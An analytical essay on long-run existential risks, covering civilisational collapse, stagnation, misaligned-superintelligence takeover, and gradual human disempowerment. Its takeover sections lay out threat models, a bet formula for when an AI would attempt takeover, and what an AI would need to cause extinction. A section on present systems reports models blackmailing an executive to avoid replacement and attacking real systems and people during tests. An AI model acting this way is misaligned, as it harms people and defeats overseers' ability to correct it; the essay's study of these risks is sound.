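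The model can't show whether real survivors would recover, because it assumes that every collapse ends in recovery. Blanco and colleagues also chose most of the numbers to fit each story rather than measuring them. The model also counts a civilisation as "active" even when it has lost most of its technology. In Living with the Land, each collapse destroys four-fifths of technology, and the revivals are too short to replace it. By the later cycles, technology peaks at less than a fifth of its starting level. A civilisation could keep becoming active again without ever getting back to where it was, so a string of collapses may be a more plausible route to permanent loss than one very deep collapse.

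Even a full recovery could leave the future worse. A delay of 10,000 years would matter fairly little in itself, since it is 1% of the million years that a typical species lasts. But the new civilisation would have to live through the invention of nuclear and biological weapons again. If that period carries a 10% chance of extinction each time, going through it twice cuts the chance of survival from 90% to 81%. Survivors might be more careful the second time, but they might also remember very little of the first.

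They might also rebuild with different values. In one of the 2024 scenarios, a collapse leads people to live more in harmony with nature. In another, oligarchs take power after an AI catastrophe and strip the Earth for their own benefit until the next collapse. If the new society's values made the future permanently 5% worse, that would be a greater loss than the 10,000-year delay, so a collapse can do lasting damage even if civilization recovers.

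### Stagnation

Civilisation could also survive but stop advancing. In *Long-Term Trajectories of Human Civilization*, Baum, Armstrong and colleagues (2019) sort long-run futures into four classes: civilisation stays much as it is, suffers a catastrophe, undergoes a radical technological transformation, or expands into space. A future can belong to several classes, since new technology could lead to catastrophe or to expansion. They think the status quo is unlikely to last into the distant future, particularly because of astronomical changes. Today's trends would also probably produce a very different civilisation if they continued long enough.

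Bostrom counts any permanent halt in progress short of technological maturity as an existential catastrophe, even if everyone lives well, because humanity would leave unused nearly all the time and space available to a mature civilisation.

Civilization could stagnate if it ran out of researchers. In more than half of the world's countries, women now have too few children to keep the population steady in the long run. If the number of researchers shrank by 1% a year forever, all their future research would add up to only 100 years of work at today's level. In his 2022 paper *The End of Economic Growth?*, the economist Charles Jones showed how living standards could level off as a shrinking population produced fewer and fewer ideas.

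Ideas may also be getting harder to find. In 2020 the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated that doubling the density of computer chips took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Neither trend has to last. For example, groups that have large families will make up a growing share of the population if their children have large families too.

AI that does research greatly weakens both arguments, because people can copy it instead of waiting for a new generation to grow up. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, discuss how AI could fit a century of progress into a decade. Stan (2026), in *The window for action may close*, reports that the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic, think automating AI research could trigger an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly builds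 better AI. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects one to start in 2027, according to jefftk (2026), in *Reading Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. A population shrinking by 1% a year takes about 70 years to halve, so AI would have time to take over much of the work even if that forecast is decades too early.

Alarm about AI could make a deliberate halt to its development more likely. In the UnHerd interview, Bostrom worried about a "permafrost" in which AI becomes so stigmatised that nobody ever develops it. He thought this unlikely, though less so than a year earlier. He would also like superintelligence to arrive before the most dangerous biotechnology and nanotechnology, so that it can help people manage them. If each of the three carried a 10% risk of extinction, the total risk from facing them one after another would be about 27%. If AI came first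 and made the other two safe, the total would be 10%. Bostrom accepts that people also need time to prepare for AI.

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, looks at the question from the point of view of people alive today. He assumes that they have 40 years left on average without superintelligence, and 1,400 if it goes well, because medicine could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old. If x is the chance that it kills everyone immediately, launching now gives a longer life expectancy than never launching when

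(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any risk below about 97%. The result is much less dramatic if people can wait while safety improves. With a risk that starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year, the best wait under Bostrom's formula is about nine years. He suggests going "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means building a finished system quickly and then pausing briefly before full deployment, because he expects safety work to go fastest once developers have that system to study.

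The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *full speed ahead*, treats Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* as a case for accelerating AI and calls that position abhorrent. The 97% figure is a poor guide to how much existential risk is acceptable, because it leaves out future generations. In a note on the paper's online version, Bostrom says he had planned to analyse the timing that would minimise existential risk, but left that for later work that "might never get done".

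A simple calculation shows how much this could matter. Bostrom describes a 2021 model by D. Binder that weighs the danger of launching superintelligence against the other dangers people face while they wait. On this approach, the best time to launch is when the remaining risk from AI has fallen to

h ÷ (h + s)

where h is the yearly chance of losing the future in some other way and s is the rate at which the AI risk declines. Suppose the AI risk again starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year, while other existential risks come to 0.1% a year. The best wait is then about 38 years, instead of nine. But suppose each year of waiting also carries a 1% chance that the pause becomes permanent, and a permanent pause counts as losing everything. The best wait falls to about 16 years. These risks are invented, but they show that someone who cares about the long-run future can have good reason to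 wait much longer than Bostrom's main model suggests, and also good reason to worry about how a pause would end.

Bostrom thinks a pause in AI development is least likely to become permanent if a leading company uses up its lead, since the pause ends when a competitor catches up. A tightly enforced international ban is more likely to become permanent because nobody could continue development. It might never end, even if nobody wanted it to last forever, because people could keep postponing the launch. Competition would probably prevent repeated delays from becoming permanent stagnation unless something close to a singleton, such as a single power or international body, controlled the decision.

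### Who would fill the gap

If humans died out, another civilisation might eventually replace them. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill considers an extinction that most other mammals survive. He puts the chance that another species on Earth would rebuild civilisation at more than 50%. If none did, he thinks there is about a 50% chance that aliens would eventually settle this part of the universe. Together, these estimates imply a chance of less than roughly 25% that the region would stay empty.

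Preventing extinction would therefore do less to ensure that there is any civilisation at all than it first appears. If the replacements were as good as a human civilisation, it would be worth 75% less in the long run. More generally, its long-run value as a share of the value of humanity's future is

1 − q × r

where q is the chance of a replacement and r is how good a replacement would be compared with humanity.

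| Value of a replacement (r) | 75% chance of a replacement | 50% chance | 20% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Half as good as humanity | 62.5% | 75% | 90% |
| Equally good | 25% | 50% | 80% |
| One and a half times as good | −12.5% | 25% | 70% |

The negative figure covers only the value of what comes after the deaths of eight billion people, not the deaths themselves. Someone could accept it and still think that killing everyone would be a monstrous wrong.

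The cause of extinction also matters. An engineered disease that killed only humans would leave apes and other clever animals behind. A disaster that sterilised the planet would leave only the aliens as possible replacements, so the region would stay empty in half of cases. If the replacements were equally good, preventing the second disaster would be worth twice as much as preventing the first.

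Klotz gives some reasons to doubt that another species would take over. The longest-lived lineages, including horseshoe crabs, have nothing like general intelligence. The human brain makes up 2% of the body's mass but uses about 20% of its energy at rest, which is worthwhile only in some environments. However, general intelligence only has to evolve once more, even if it isn't the best way to survive. Klotz also cites evidence that birds with relatively large brains have lower death rates.

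A crude estimate is close to MacAskill's. In the 540 million years since animals rapidly diversified, one species has built an advanced civilisation. If that is the typical rate, the chance of at least one more in the next 500 million years is 1 − e^(−500/540), or about 60%. The true chance could be much higher or lower. A single success is very weak evidence about the rate, because nobody could make this calculation on a planet where civilisation had never appeared. But many animals already have large brains, which makes a second civilisation more likely than the historical rate alone would suggest.

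A new civilisation would also have to last. Klotz suspects that general intelligence creates existential threats, and if so, a replacement might destroy itself too. If there were a 50% chance that another species built a civilisation, but only half of such civilisations survived, the chance of a lasting successor on Earth would be 25%. With the alien estimate unchanged, the chance that the region ends up without a lasting civilisation would rise from 25% to 37.5%. The alien estimate is very uncertain because nobody has found another civilisation to learn from.

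MacAskill's broader point holds despite these doubts. If replacements are at all likely, preventing extinction partly determines which civilisation exists in the future, as well as whether one does. How much that matters depends on whether one civilisation would be better than another. Some longtermists prioritise preventing extinction because they think it is hopeless to judge this over millions of years, but they can't avoid such judgements entirely. They are harder to put off when the replacement is an AI that has just taken over from its makers.

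## Takeover by a misaligned superintelligence

In an AI takeover, AI systems gain decisive control of the world against human wishes. The usual argument for expecting one has five steps: AI comes to exceed human abilities, it pursues goals, those goals are wrong, they give it a reason to gain power over people, and it succeeds. The main critics reject different steps, and some of them disagree with each other as much as with the argument's proponents.

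The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has warned about superintelligence since the 2000s, defends the bleakest version. In its position statement *The Problem* (2024, updated December 2025), MIRI expects human extinction if researchers build superintelligence with anything like today's methods, though it thinks a sufficiently aggressive policy response could prevent this. It would be "moderately surprised" if AI more capable than any human were still two decades away.

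The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith made a more cautious case in his 2022 report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* His argument covers AI short of full superintelligence, provided it beats the best humans at some of the tasks that bring power today, such as science, political strategy or persuasion, and can plan and understand what power over people would allow it to do. Carlsmith argues that such systems may be feasible by 2070, that people would have strong incentives to use them, and that safe ones may be much harder to build than ones that only look good enough to deploy. Some might then seek power on a scale that permanently disempowers nearly everyone. He gave each step a probability, and the product was about 5% in his first draft and more than 10% after a revision.

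Carlsmith's last step is the claim that this loss of control would be an existential catastrophe. MIRI's summary has no equivalent step because MIRI expects everyone to die.

### From capability to power

MIRI's reasons for expecting AI to pass human ability are mostly physical. Transistors can switch at least ten million times faster than neurons can fire. The birth canal limited how large human brains could grow, while a company that wants ten times as much computing power can sometimes connect ten times as many chips. MIRI also points to AlphaGo Zero, a program that in three days went from knowing nothing about the board game Go to beating any human player. Go is a favourable example because a program can play millions of games against itself and always knows who won, but it can't practise taking over a country millions of times.

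In 2025 many critics thought that progress was stalling well before this point. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them* cites the "modest" improvement in OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which made up answers about 37% of the time, and many researchers' view that general AI won't come from systems built to predict the next word. Later progress has weakened this objection. The *June 2026 progress report* (2026) from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, describes agents that finish software projects that take experts days or weeks, at least where progress is easy to check.

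The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor raise a stronger objection in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, which distinguishes capability from power. A system can be excellent at its work and still lack access to the things it would need to control the world, and people can decide how much access to give it.

The next step in the argument is that advanced AI will be goal-directed, meaning that it will keep working towards a result, notice obstacles and find ways around them. This doesn't require consciousness or feelings. Someone who wants AI to run a business for a year needs a system that works this way. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his work on nanotechnology, argues that superintelligence doesn't have to take this form. It could instead be a large collection of specialised services, each of which does a limited task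 and then stops. Drexler is probably right that people could build AI this way, but goal-directed agents are useful, and developers now compete to sell them.

More critics reject the claim that the goals will be wrong. The worry is that training rewards behaviour, and many different goals can produce the same behaviour during training. Proponents compare training to natural selection, which favoured ancestors who left more offspring, yet their descendants use contraception. The AI researchers Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope argue in *AI is easy to control* (2023) that this is a poor comparison. Evolution could only select among genomes, while developers can inspect a network and adjust every connection in it towards the behaviour they want. Current systems also learn from an enormous amount of human writing, which is full of human values.

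Those advantages make a completely alien set of goals less likely, but they help less when the people or programs grading the AI can't tell good work from work that only looks good. Training then rewards looking good, and this problem should get worse as AI attempts tasks that its graders couldn't do themselves. Carlsmith's argument can also still work if alignment is possible but some companies deploy systems that are not quite safe because the safe ones take longer.

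A wrong goal could lead an AI to seize power because almost any goal is easier to achieve with more resources and without someone switching the system off. Bostrom calls this instrumental convergence. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Mikołaj and Krzysztof Sienicki accept that controlling resources could help a system achieve its other objectives, but point out that not every capable AI must therefore seek power or resist intervention.

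A simple bet shows when it would. Let u be how well the AI's goals would be served if it cooperated, U how well if it took over, and p the chance that a takeover attempt would succeed. If failure is worth nothing, the attempt is the better bet when

p > u ÷ U

Suppose an AI has the goal of solving one mathematical problem, and cooperating would get it 95% of what a takeover could. It should attempt a takeover only if the chance of success is above 95%. If its goals could absorb unlimited resources and a takeover would serve them a thousand times better than cooperation, a chance above 0.1% is enough. Whether a takeover is worth attempting therefore depends heavily on whether the AI's goals are modest or insatiable. This calculation leaves out any aversion to deceiving or harming people, which developers try to train into AI systems.

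The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow tested the general claim in *Instrumental Divergence* (2024) by imagining agents with randomly chosen desires. He found that rationality makes such agents more likely to keep their desires, leave less to chance and keep more choices open later. He found no general tendency to acquire resources, and concluded that his results give at best weak support to the case for catastrophe. The AI researcher Yann LeCun goes further and attributes the human urge to dominate to evolution rather than intelligence. That seems true of humans, but it doesn't address the argument, which is about what an AI would find useful rather than innate urges.

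### Barriers between an AI and extinction

Takeover and extinction could each happen without the other. An AI could take over and rule billions of living people, or a terrorist could use an obedient AI to design a disease that killed everyone.

Sienicki and Sienicki describe the route from an AI failure to extinction as a chain. A hazard has to affect the real world, spread widely, escape every attempt to stop it and become a catastrophe for civilisation, and then the survivors have to fail to preserve or rebuild what they need. Each link requires its own evidence. For example, an AI breaking out of a test environment is evidence about the beginning of the chain, but it is little evidence about whether islanders with stored food would survive.

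The most detailed work on those later links comes from RAND, an American research organisation best known for its studies of nuclear strategy. Michael Vermeer, who led RAND's three-person team, explains its 2025 report in the Scientific American article *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* The team began with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat. They asked only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would try.

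Nuclear weapons seem unlikely to cause human extinction, even if an AI launched all of the roughly 12,000 warheads in the world. They would produce less ash than the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs, and they couldn't irradiate all the farmland. Diseases are a more plausible threat. A designed combination could probably kill nearly 100% of the people it reached, but a few thousand survivors might be enough to revive the species, so the AI would also have to reach every community that had cut itself off. An AI could also try to heat the planet. Carbon dioxide wouldn't be enough to cause extinction, but a few hundred megatons of much stronger greenhouse gases would, which is less than the mass of plastic the world makes every year.

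Vermeer's team concluded that an AI would need four things to cause human extinction: the objective of doing so, control of the key physical systems, the ability to win human help while hiding its actions, and the ability to carry on without human support. If each had a 50% chance and they were independent, the chance of all four would be about 6%. But they may not be independent, because a superintelligence good enough at strategy to get control of chemical plants might also be good at hiding what the plants were making. In the extreme case where a single ability determines all four, the chance is still 50%.

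The RAND analysis covers only methods that people understand, so it can't rule out one that nobody has thought of. It also deals mainly with an AI that has to fight a functioning human society. After a takeover, most of the obstacles would be gone, because an AI that ran the world's factories would have no inspectors to hide from and no need for human helpers. The takeover itself is therefore the hardest part, and whether humans survived afterwards would depend largely on the AI's goals.

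### Why an AI in control might or might not kill everyone

People could die as a side effect of a growing AI economy. Humanity uses about 20 terawatts of power, while Earth absorbs roughly 120,000 terawatts of sunlight. Starting from 20 terawatts, an industry that doubled its energy use every year would match that in about 13 years, and its waste heat would raise the average surface temperature by roughly 50°C. This could happen without anyone intending it, if the AI cared more about production than about people. Vermeer says that none of his team's extinction scenarios could happen by accident, but those scenarios don't include an economy of this kind.

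An AI might also kill people because they could stop it, for example by using nuclear weapons or building another superintelligence with different goals. This gives the AI a good reason to attack early, while the outcome is uncertain. The reason is weaker once the AI has won, since people without computer chips or weapons would be about as threatening as chimpanzees are now.

However, an AI would give up very little by keeping humans alive. Earth intercepts only about one part in two billion of the Sun's light, so an AI could leave the planet alone and use the rest of the solar system. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, replied to this argument in a 2024 essay by comparing the AI to a man with $170 billion. The same fraction of his fortune is about $77, but he wouldn't give a stranger $77 just because he could afford to. The analogy is fair as far as it goes, because the AI would need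 at least some reason to make even a small sacrifice.

In a 2023 exchange with Nate Soares of MIRI, Christiano argued that a misaligned AI might spare humans because it might well have some slight concern for the beings that made it, and slight concern would be enough when keeping them alive would take so few resources. Soares doubted that such concern would lead an AI to let people go on living as they wished. It might like something about humans but satisfy that preference better with creatures it designed itself, much as people who liked wolves ended up breeding pugs.

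People could also offer the AI a bargain. An AI that thinks it has a 30% chance of winning should prefer a guaranteed third of what victory would bring, if it believes people will keep their word. In the formula above, the offer raises u, the value of cooperating. It would do little to persuade an AI that was nearly certain to win, so people would have to make the offer early, while they could still shut the system down.

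Surviving a takeover would matter enormously to the eight billion people involved, but it might have almost no bearing on whether the takeover was an existential catastrophe. People could live comfortably on a protected Earth and never again have a say in what happened anywhere else. Sienicki and Sienicki call this permanent disempowerment and count it separately from extinction for that reason.

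### Evidence from present systems

Current AI systems provide some evidence about goals and a little about power. In a 2025 experiment, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gave AI models from several developers control of email at a fictional company. The emails showed that an executive planned to replace the model and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed him in 96% of runs of one version of the experiment, and some other companies' models did so nearly as often. Anthropic had designed the scenario to leave few other ways to avoid being replaced, so the result shows that models can resort to blackmail under pressure, but it doesn't show how often they would do so in ordinary use.

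In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute asked Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The institute had deliberately left internet access on, and the model ran without its usual cyber safeguards. In 9 of 43 runs it took actions outside the test that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). It submitted malicious code to a real software project and made fake accounts to pressure the maintainer.

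The model may have treated everything as part of the exercise, so the institute replayed the scenario and told it that the target was a real, unrelated person. The attack rate did not fall, even though the model often described such an attack as harmful when asked separately. This is quite good evidence that knowing human values doesn't guarantee acting on them. It is much weaker evidence of a desire for power, because all the attacks served the small task the model was given.

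Such cases also seem to be rare. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four others in which Claude models broke into real systems. Evaluators had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but because of a configuration mistake they did have access. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access. The scan found nothing else as severe, though it could have missed cases, since the company's earlier search had overlooked one of the four.

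Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in August 2026 to join METR. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026), he mentions that hundreds of OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. He thinks it was partly luck that Anthropic hadn't had an incident as bad, and he expects much worse if companies keep racing.

Anthropic rates the catastrophic risk from misalignment in its models as low. It had rated this risk "very low" before August 2026, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). In the *Risk Report* (2026) itself, Anthropic argues that models are unlikely to have strong abilities that they conceal, that severe misalignment throughout a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that safeguards would probably catch most lesser problems. For pervasive hidden misalignment,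 the case that matters most for takeover, Anthropic says only that its safeguards are "somewhat likely" to prevent catastrophe. It also acknowledges that models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

METR reviewed this case in October 2026. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) tended to agree that the risk was low as of July. Their main reason was the models' limited capabilities, rather than the quality of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. The review was fairly lightweight and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication, though it removed nothing.

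The reason for the low rating matters more than the rating itself, because safety that comes from limited capability disappears as capability grows, and AI is starting to speed up that growth. If the models had been safe because their goals were good, more capable successors might be safe too. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published two weeks later, again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but added that the models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that accelerates AI research.

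The evidence for the first two steps of the argument is now strong, at least for highly capable agents. There is some evidence for wrong goals, though it mostly shows AIs cutting corners on tasks. Nobody has seen an AI pursue long-term power over people in the real world, or seen one that could plausibly gain it. We would expect this if the argument were wrong, but also if it were right and AI were still too weak to try.

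### What an AI civilisation would be worth

An AI that killed everyone would still be there afterwards, whereas an asteroid that did so might leave this part of the universe empty. Since more resources help with most goals, the AI's civilisation would probably keep growing. A replacement is then certain, so the earlier formula for the long-run loss, 1 − q × r, becomes 1 − r, where r is how good the AI's civilisation would be compared with humanity's. If the AI filled the galaxy with suffering, r would be negative and the loss would be more than 100%.

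A takeover can also be worse than an ordinary extinction, depending mostly on how good the AI civilisation would be. On MacAskill's estimates, a disease that killed only humans would destroy about 25% of the future's long-run value if the species or aliens that replaced them were equally good. An expanding AI would leave no room for such replacements. A takeover by a worthless AI civilisation would therefore destroy all of that value, about four times as much as the disease, while a takeover by one more than three-quarters as good as humanity's would destroy less than 25%.

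Yudkowsky gave the classic argument for a value of r near zero in his 2009 essay *Value is Fragile*. He thinks a future will contain almost nothing of worth unless it is shaped by something that has inherited human values in detail. A mind with every human value except boredom might find the single best experience and repeat it forever, with no variety or discovery. Each moment would be fine, but the future as a whole would be close to worthless.

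The argument depends on how the parts of value combine. Suppose a good future has ten equally important ingredients, and an AI secures nine of them completely and none of the tenth. If value is the sum of the ingredients, 90% of it remains, but if it is their product, none does. Yudkowsky claims that several ingredients, though not all, are essential in this way. Powerful optimisation makes losing one more likely, because an AI that pursues nine things as far as possible will sacrifice any amount of the tenth for a tiny gain in the others.

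The researcher Katja Grace is less convinced, and in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022) she compares values with faces. Nobody could write out a complete definition of a human face, and a definition that left out the nose would produce monstrous faces. But programs that learn from photographs draw good faces, and AI might learn human values in the same way. I think this weakens Yudkowsky's argument without refuting it.

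A program can draw a typical face more easily than it can find the best possible one. When researchers search for the image that an image-recognition network scores highest, they often get a pattern that no person would recognise. Similarly, a superintelligence that copied ordinary good behaviour might be safe, while one that searched for the most extreme way to satisfy its values might not be.

The argument that human values are fragile may also imply more than Yudkowsky wants. Carlsmith pointed out in his 2024 essay *An even deeper atheism* that people's values differ too. If small differences become disastrous under extreme optimisation, most people should be nearly as afraid of a stranger who controls a superintelligence as of the superintelligence itself. The economist Robin Hanson similarly claims that human descendants would drift as far from today's values as AI would. Anyone who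 expects the stranger to do fairly well needs to explain why an AI trained on human writing would do so much worse. Possible explanations, such as shared biology, make the argument less simple.

Christiano's 2018 essay *When is unaligned AI morally valuable?* separates two properties that people easily confuse. An AI might deserve moral concern because it can suffer or flourish. It might also be a good successor, meaning that a world it controlled would be a good one. A conscious AI with the goal of covering planets in identical machines could deserve moral concern without being a good successor. Although torturing it would be wrong, giving it the universe would be a terrible mistake. Christiano worries that people will hand over control to AI systems because they sympathise with them, particularly as companies can design systems to attract sympathy.

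He leaves open the possibility that some unaligned AIs would be good successors. One candidate he considers is a civilisation that evolved inside a simulation, under conditions like those that produced humans. Such beings might be cooperative, curious and loving for much the same reasons that people are. If some unaligned AIs would be nearly as good as humanity, knowing which ones would give people a second-best option if alignment failed. But no one has a reliable way to tell which ones would be, and a mistake would be permanent.

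Others welcome AI successors more readily. The roboticist Hans Moravec described future machines as humanity's children in *Mind Children* (1988), and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued in a 2023 talk that people should prepare for succession by AI rather than resist it. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, considers this way of thinking dangerous. In *Suicidal Compassion* (2026), he warns that utilitarians at AI companies imagine a cosmos full of blissful AIs and might risk human extinction to create it.

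How valuable people think an AI civilisation would be if it replaced humanity could affect their decisions now. Suppose that delaying superintelligence would cut the chance of takeover by one percentage point but raise the chance of extinction from other causes, which would leave no successor, by 0.2 points. Someone who thinks an AI civilisation would be worthless would expect the delay to gain 0.8% of the future's value overall. Someone who thinks it would be 90% as good as a human one would expect the delay to gain 0.1% and lose 0.2%, so they would build superintelligence without waiting.

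Utilitarianism supports this conclusion only if we can be confident that the AIs would be conscious and happy, and that they would go on creating happy beings even when something else served their goals better. We have very little basis for confidence about any of these. A utilitarian who was unsure would have a strong reason to wait, because a good AI civilisation could still be created later, while human extinction would be permanent. Hendrycks is right that a few people at AI companies should not decide this for everyone else, and many people would reject the trade even if the AIs were certain to be happy.

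How a successor came to power would also be evidence about its values. If people chose to share the world with AI after long study, they would have some grounds for expecting it to go well. An AI that deceived and killed its makers to get its way might still build something wonderful, but it would have shown that it was willing to harm other minds that got in its way.

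## Gradual loss of human control without a takeover

People could lose control of the future without any AI plotting against them. Companies, governments and individuals would hand tasks to machines that did them better or more cheaply, until people no longer had the power to take those tasks back. Researchers use the term "gradual disempowerment" for this loss of human influence as AI replaces people in the economy, culture and government.

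The idea draws heavily on Christiano's 2019 essay *What failure looks like*. The essay's opening scenario depends on the difference between goals that are easy to measure and goals that aren't. A political campaign can try many messages on a voter and measure which ones work. Helping that voter decide whether the candidate would create the kind of society they want is much harder, because there is no quick way to measure success. The scenario doesn't require AI systems that seek influence and eventually escape human control, which another part of the essay discusses.

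Machine learning widens this gap because it can search a huge number of strategies for whatever raises the measured score. For example, better policing might cut reported crime by at most 30%, while discouraging victims from coming forward might cut it by 90%. A police chief who tries a handful of ideas may never find anything more effective than better policing, but a system that tries thousands will probably discover that it can discourage victims from reporting, and will score that three times as highly.

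Christiano expects people to notice such problems and fix them for a while. Eventually the fixes would become too complicated for humans, so AI would design them, with the results judged by other measurements. Companies would increasingly profit by manipulating customers and regulators. Investors would own shares in these companies, but their advisers would persuade them that their money was changing the world when it wasn't. Any country that slowed down would fall behind economically and militarily. Since people really would be getting richer for a time, well-informed observers could disagree about whether anything had gone wrong.

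Christiano presents gradual loss of human control as what happens if alignment fails. If failed alignment were its only possible cause, solving alignment would prevent it.

### Why institutions serve people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that aligning each AI with its designers' intentions would not be enough to keep humans in control. They say economies, cultures and states serve people as well as they do partly because people deliberately steer them, by voting or choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems can't run without people. A company has to attract staff, and a government needs taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Nobody has seen a modern society without this dependence, so it's hard to tell how much it contributes to people being treated well.

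Workers receive roughly 60% of the economy's income, which gives ordinary people most of their spending power and therefore much of their influence over what companies produce. If AI could do the same work for less, companies that kept their human staff would lose business to competitors that used AI. People would also drop out of decisions about what to build and where to invest. More output could then go to whatever helped companies grow, such as chips and power stations, and less to things people want.

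Culture has depended on people too, because they create ideas, choose among them and pass them on. The researcher Tom Davidson, who disputes other parts of the argument, accepts this part in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). Cultures have had to keep people alive and productive, and that constraint disappears once human labour is obsolete. Today, a movement that persuaded its followers to stop working would soon run short of money. If machines did the work and also wrote the propaganda, the movement could keep growing no matter how badly its followers fared.

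People might try to use one kind of influence to protect another, for example by voting for laws that preserve jobs. However, companies that profit from automation can spend some of that money on lobbying and on changing public opinion. If they succeed, people lose more income and have less to spend on defending their remaining political influence. Kulveit and colleagues think these links between systems would make the process so hard to stop.

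### From taxes to votes

Taxation shows how losing economic power could lead to losing political power. The United States federal government gets more than four-fifths of its revenue from individual income and payroll taxes, and most of that comes from wages. Here is an invented country in which automation triples national income while wages collapse:

| | Before automation | After automation |
|---|---|---|
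| National income | 100 | 300 |
| Wages | 60 | 15 |
| Income from capital | 40 | 285 |
| Revenue from a 30% tax on everything | 30 | 90 |
| Share of revenue that comes from wages | 60% | 5% |

Before automation, the government has a financial reason to keep workers healthy, educated and willing to cooperate. A national strike would cut off 60% of its revenue directly and much of the rest indirectly, because most machines need operators. After automation, a strike would threaten only about 5% of revenue. Schools and hospitals would still benefit people, but they would no longer pay for themselves through higher tax revenue.

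The government would also need fewer people to carry out its orders. In October 1989, East German security forces stood aside as about 70,000 protesters marched through Leipzig, and the regime fell soon afterwards. Automated police might never stand aside. Elections could continue, but a government that ignored the result would have little to fear from strikes, tax revolts or mutinies. The companies paying nearly all the tax would have the bargaining power that workers had lost, and could use it to demand laws that favoured further automation.

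Kulveit and colleagues compare this with rentier states, which get their income from oil or other resources rather than from taxing their people. Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine make a similar argument in *The Intelligence Curse* (2025). Collins, in *A gradual disempowerment reading list*, sums it up as the claim that states and companies won't care about people they don't need.

The evidence from oil is mixed. The political scientist Michael Ross found in 2001 that oil exporters tended to be less democratic, but Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo tracked countries from as early as 1800 and found in 2011 that resource wealth did not generally make them more authoritarian. Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil and has remained one. That is encouraging for countries with strong institutions, although Norway's government still depends on its people as workers, officials and soldiers.

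The table also gives some grounds for hope. The government's revenue rises by 60 while wages fall by 45, so it could replace all the lost wages and still have money left over. The danger is that the government would no longer have to look after everyone.

### A slow build-up to a crash

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, describes another gradual route, which she calls "accumulative" risk. In this scenario, many smaller harms from AI weaken society until some trigger causes a collapse from which it can't recover. She contrasts this with "decisive" risk, in which an abrupt event, such as a takeover by a superintelligence, ruins the future.

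Her scenario is set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% control more than 70% of the world's wealth. Fake videos and personalised propaganda have made sensible public debate almost impossible. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. Financial markets crash, people who no longer trust any source of information can't organise a response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

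In Kulveit and colleagues' account, people could lose control without any crash. Factories and power stations could work better than ever, but not for people's benefit. This danger therefore calls for different remedies from the collapse Kasirzadeh describes. Spare transformers, offline backups and trustworthy news would make that collapse less likely, but they would do little for citizens whose government no longer needed them. A long blackout might even improve those citizens' bargaining position for a while by making human workers necessary again.

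Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilisations have collapsed without humanity losing its future. She replies that today's world is far more connected, and that COVID-19 showed how quickly a local crisis can become global. This is a good reason to expect a collapse to spread, but not to expect it to be permanent. Her weaker version of the hypothesis, in which accumulating harms lead to a catastrophe that need not be existential, is easier to defend.

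Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, treats both accounts as gradual loss of control and suggests the 2010 Flash Crash as a partial precedent. In less than half an hour, interacting trading algorithms helped wipe almost $1 trillion off American share values, and prices rebounded. The switch to automated trading had taken years. The crash is quite a good precedent for the hidden fragility that worries Kasirzadeh, but a poor one for permanent loss of control because the market recovered quickly.

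### What would make the loss permanent

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* counts people as permanently disempowered only if they have lost meaningful influence over civilisation's direction and have no realistic way to regain it. People can hand over a great deal of work to AI without being disempowered, even if they don't supervise every decision or understand every machine, as long as they can still challenge decisions, change the goals and revise the rules.

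People might lose that ability through dependence. If no human had run a power grid for 50 years, switching off the AI that ran it could cause a very long blackout. Competition could also trap them, since a country that went back to human workers might become much poorer and weaker than its rivals. These obstacles are serious but not obviously permanent, because people can train engineers and countries can sign treaties.

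Christiano described a more lasting obstacle on the podcast AXRP (2021). By that stage, he said, people would have built a collective system much more powerful than themselves. Almost all the "people" doing anything in the world would be AIs that didn't want to reverse the changes, and they could stop anyone who tried. The result would be much the same as after an AI takeover, but without anyone having had to fight for it.

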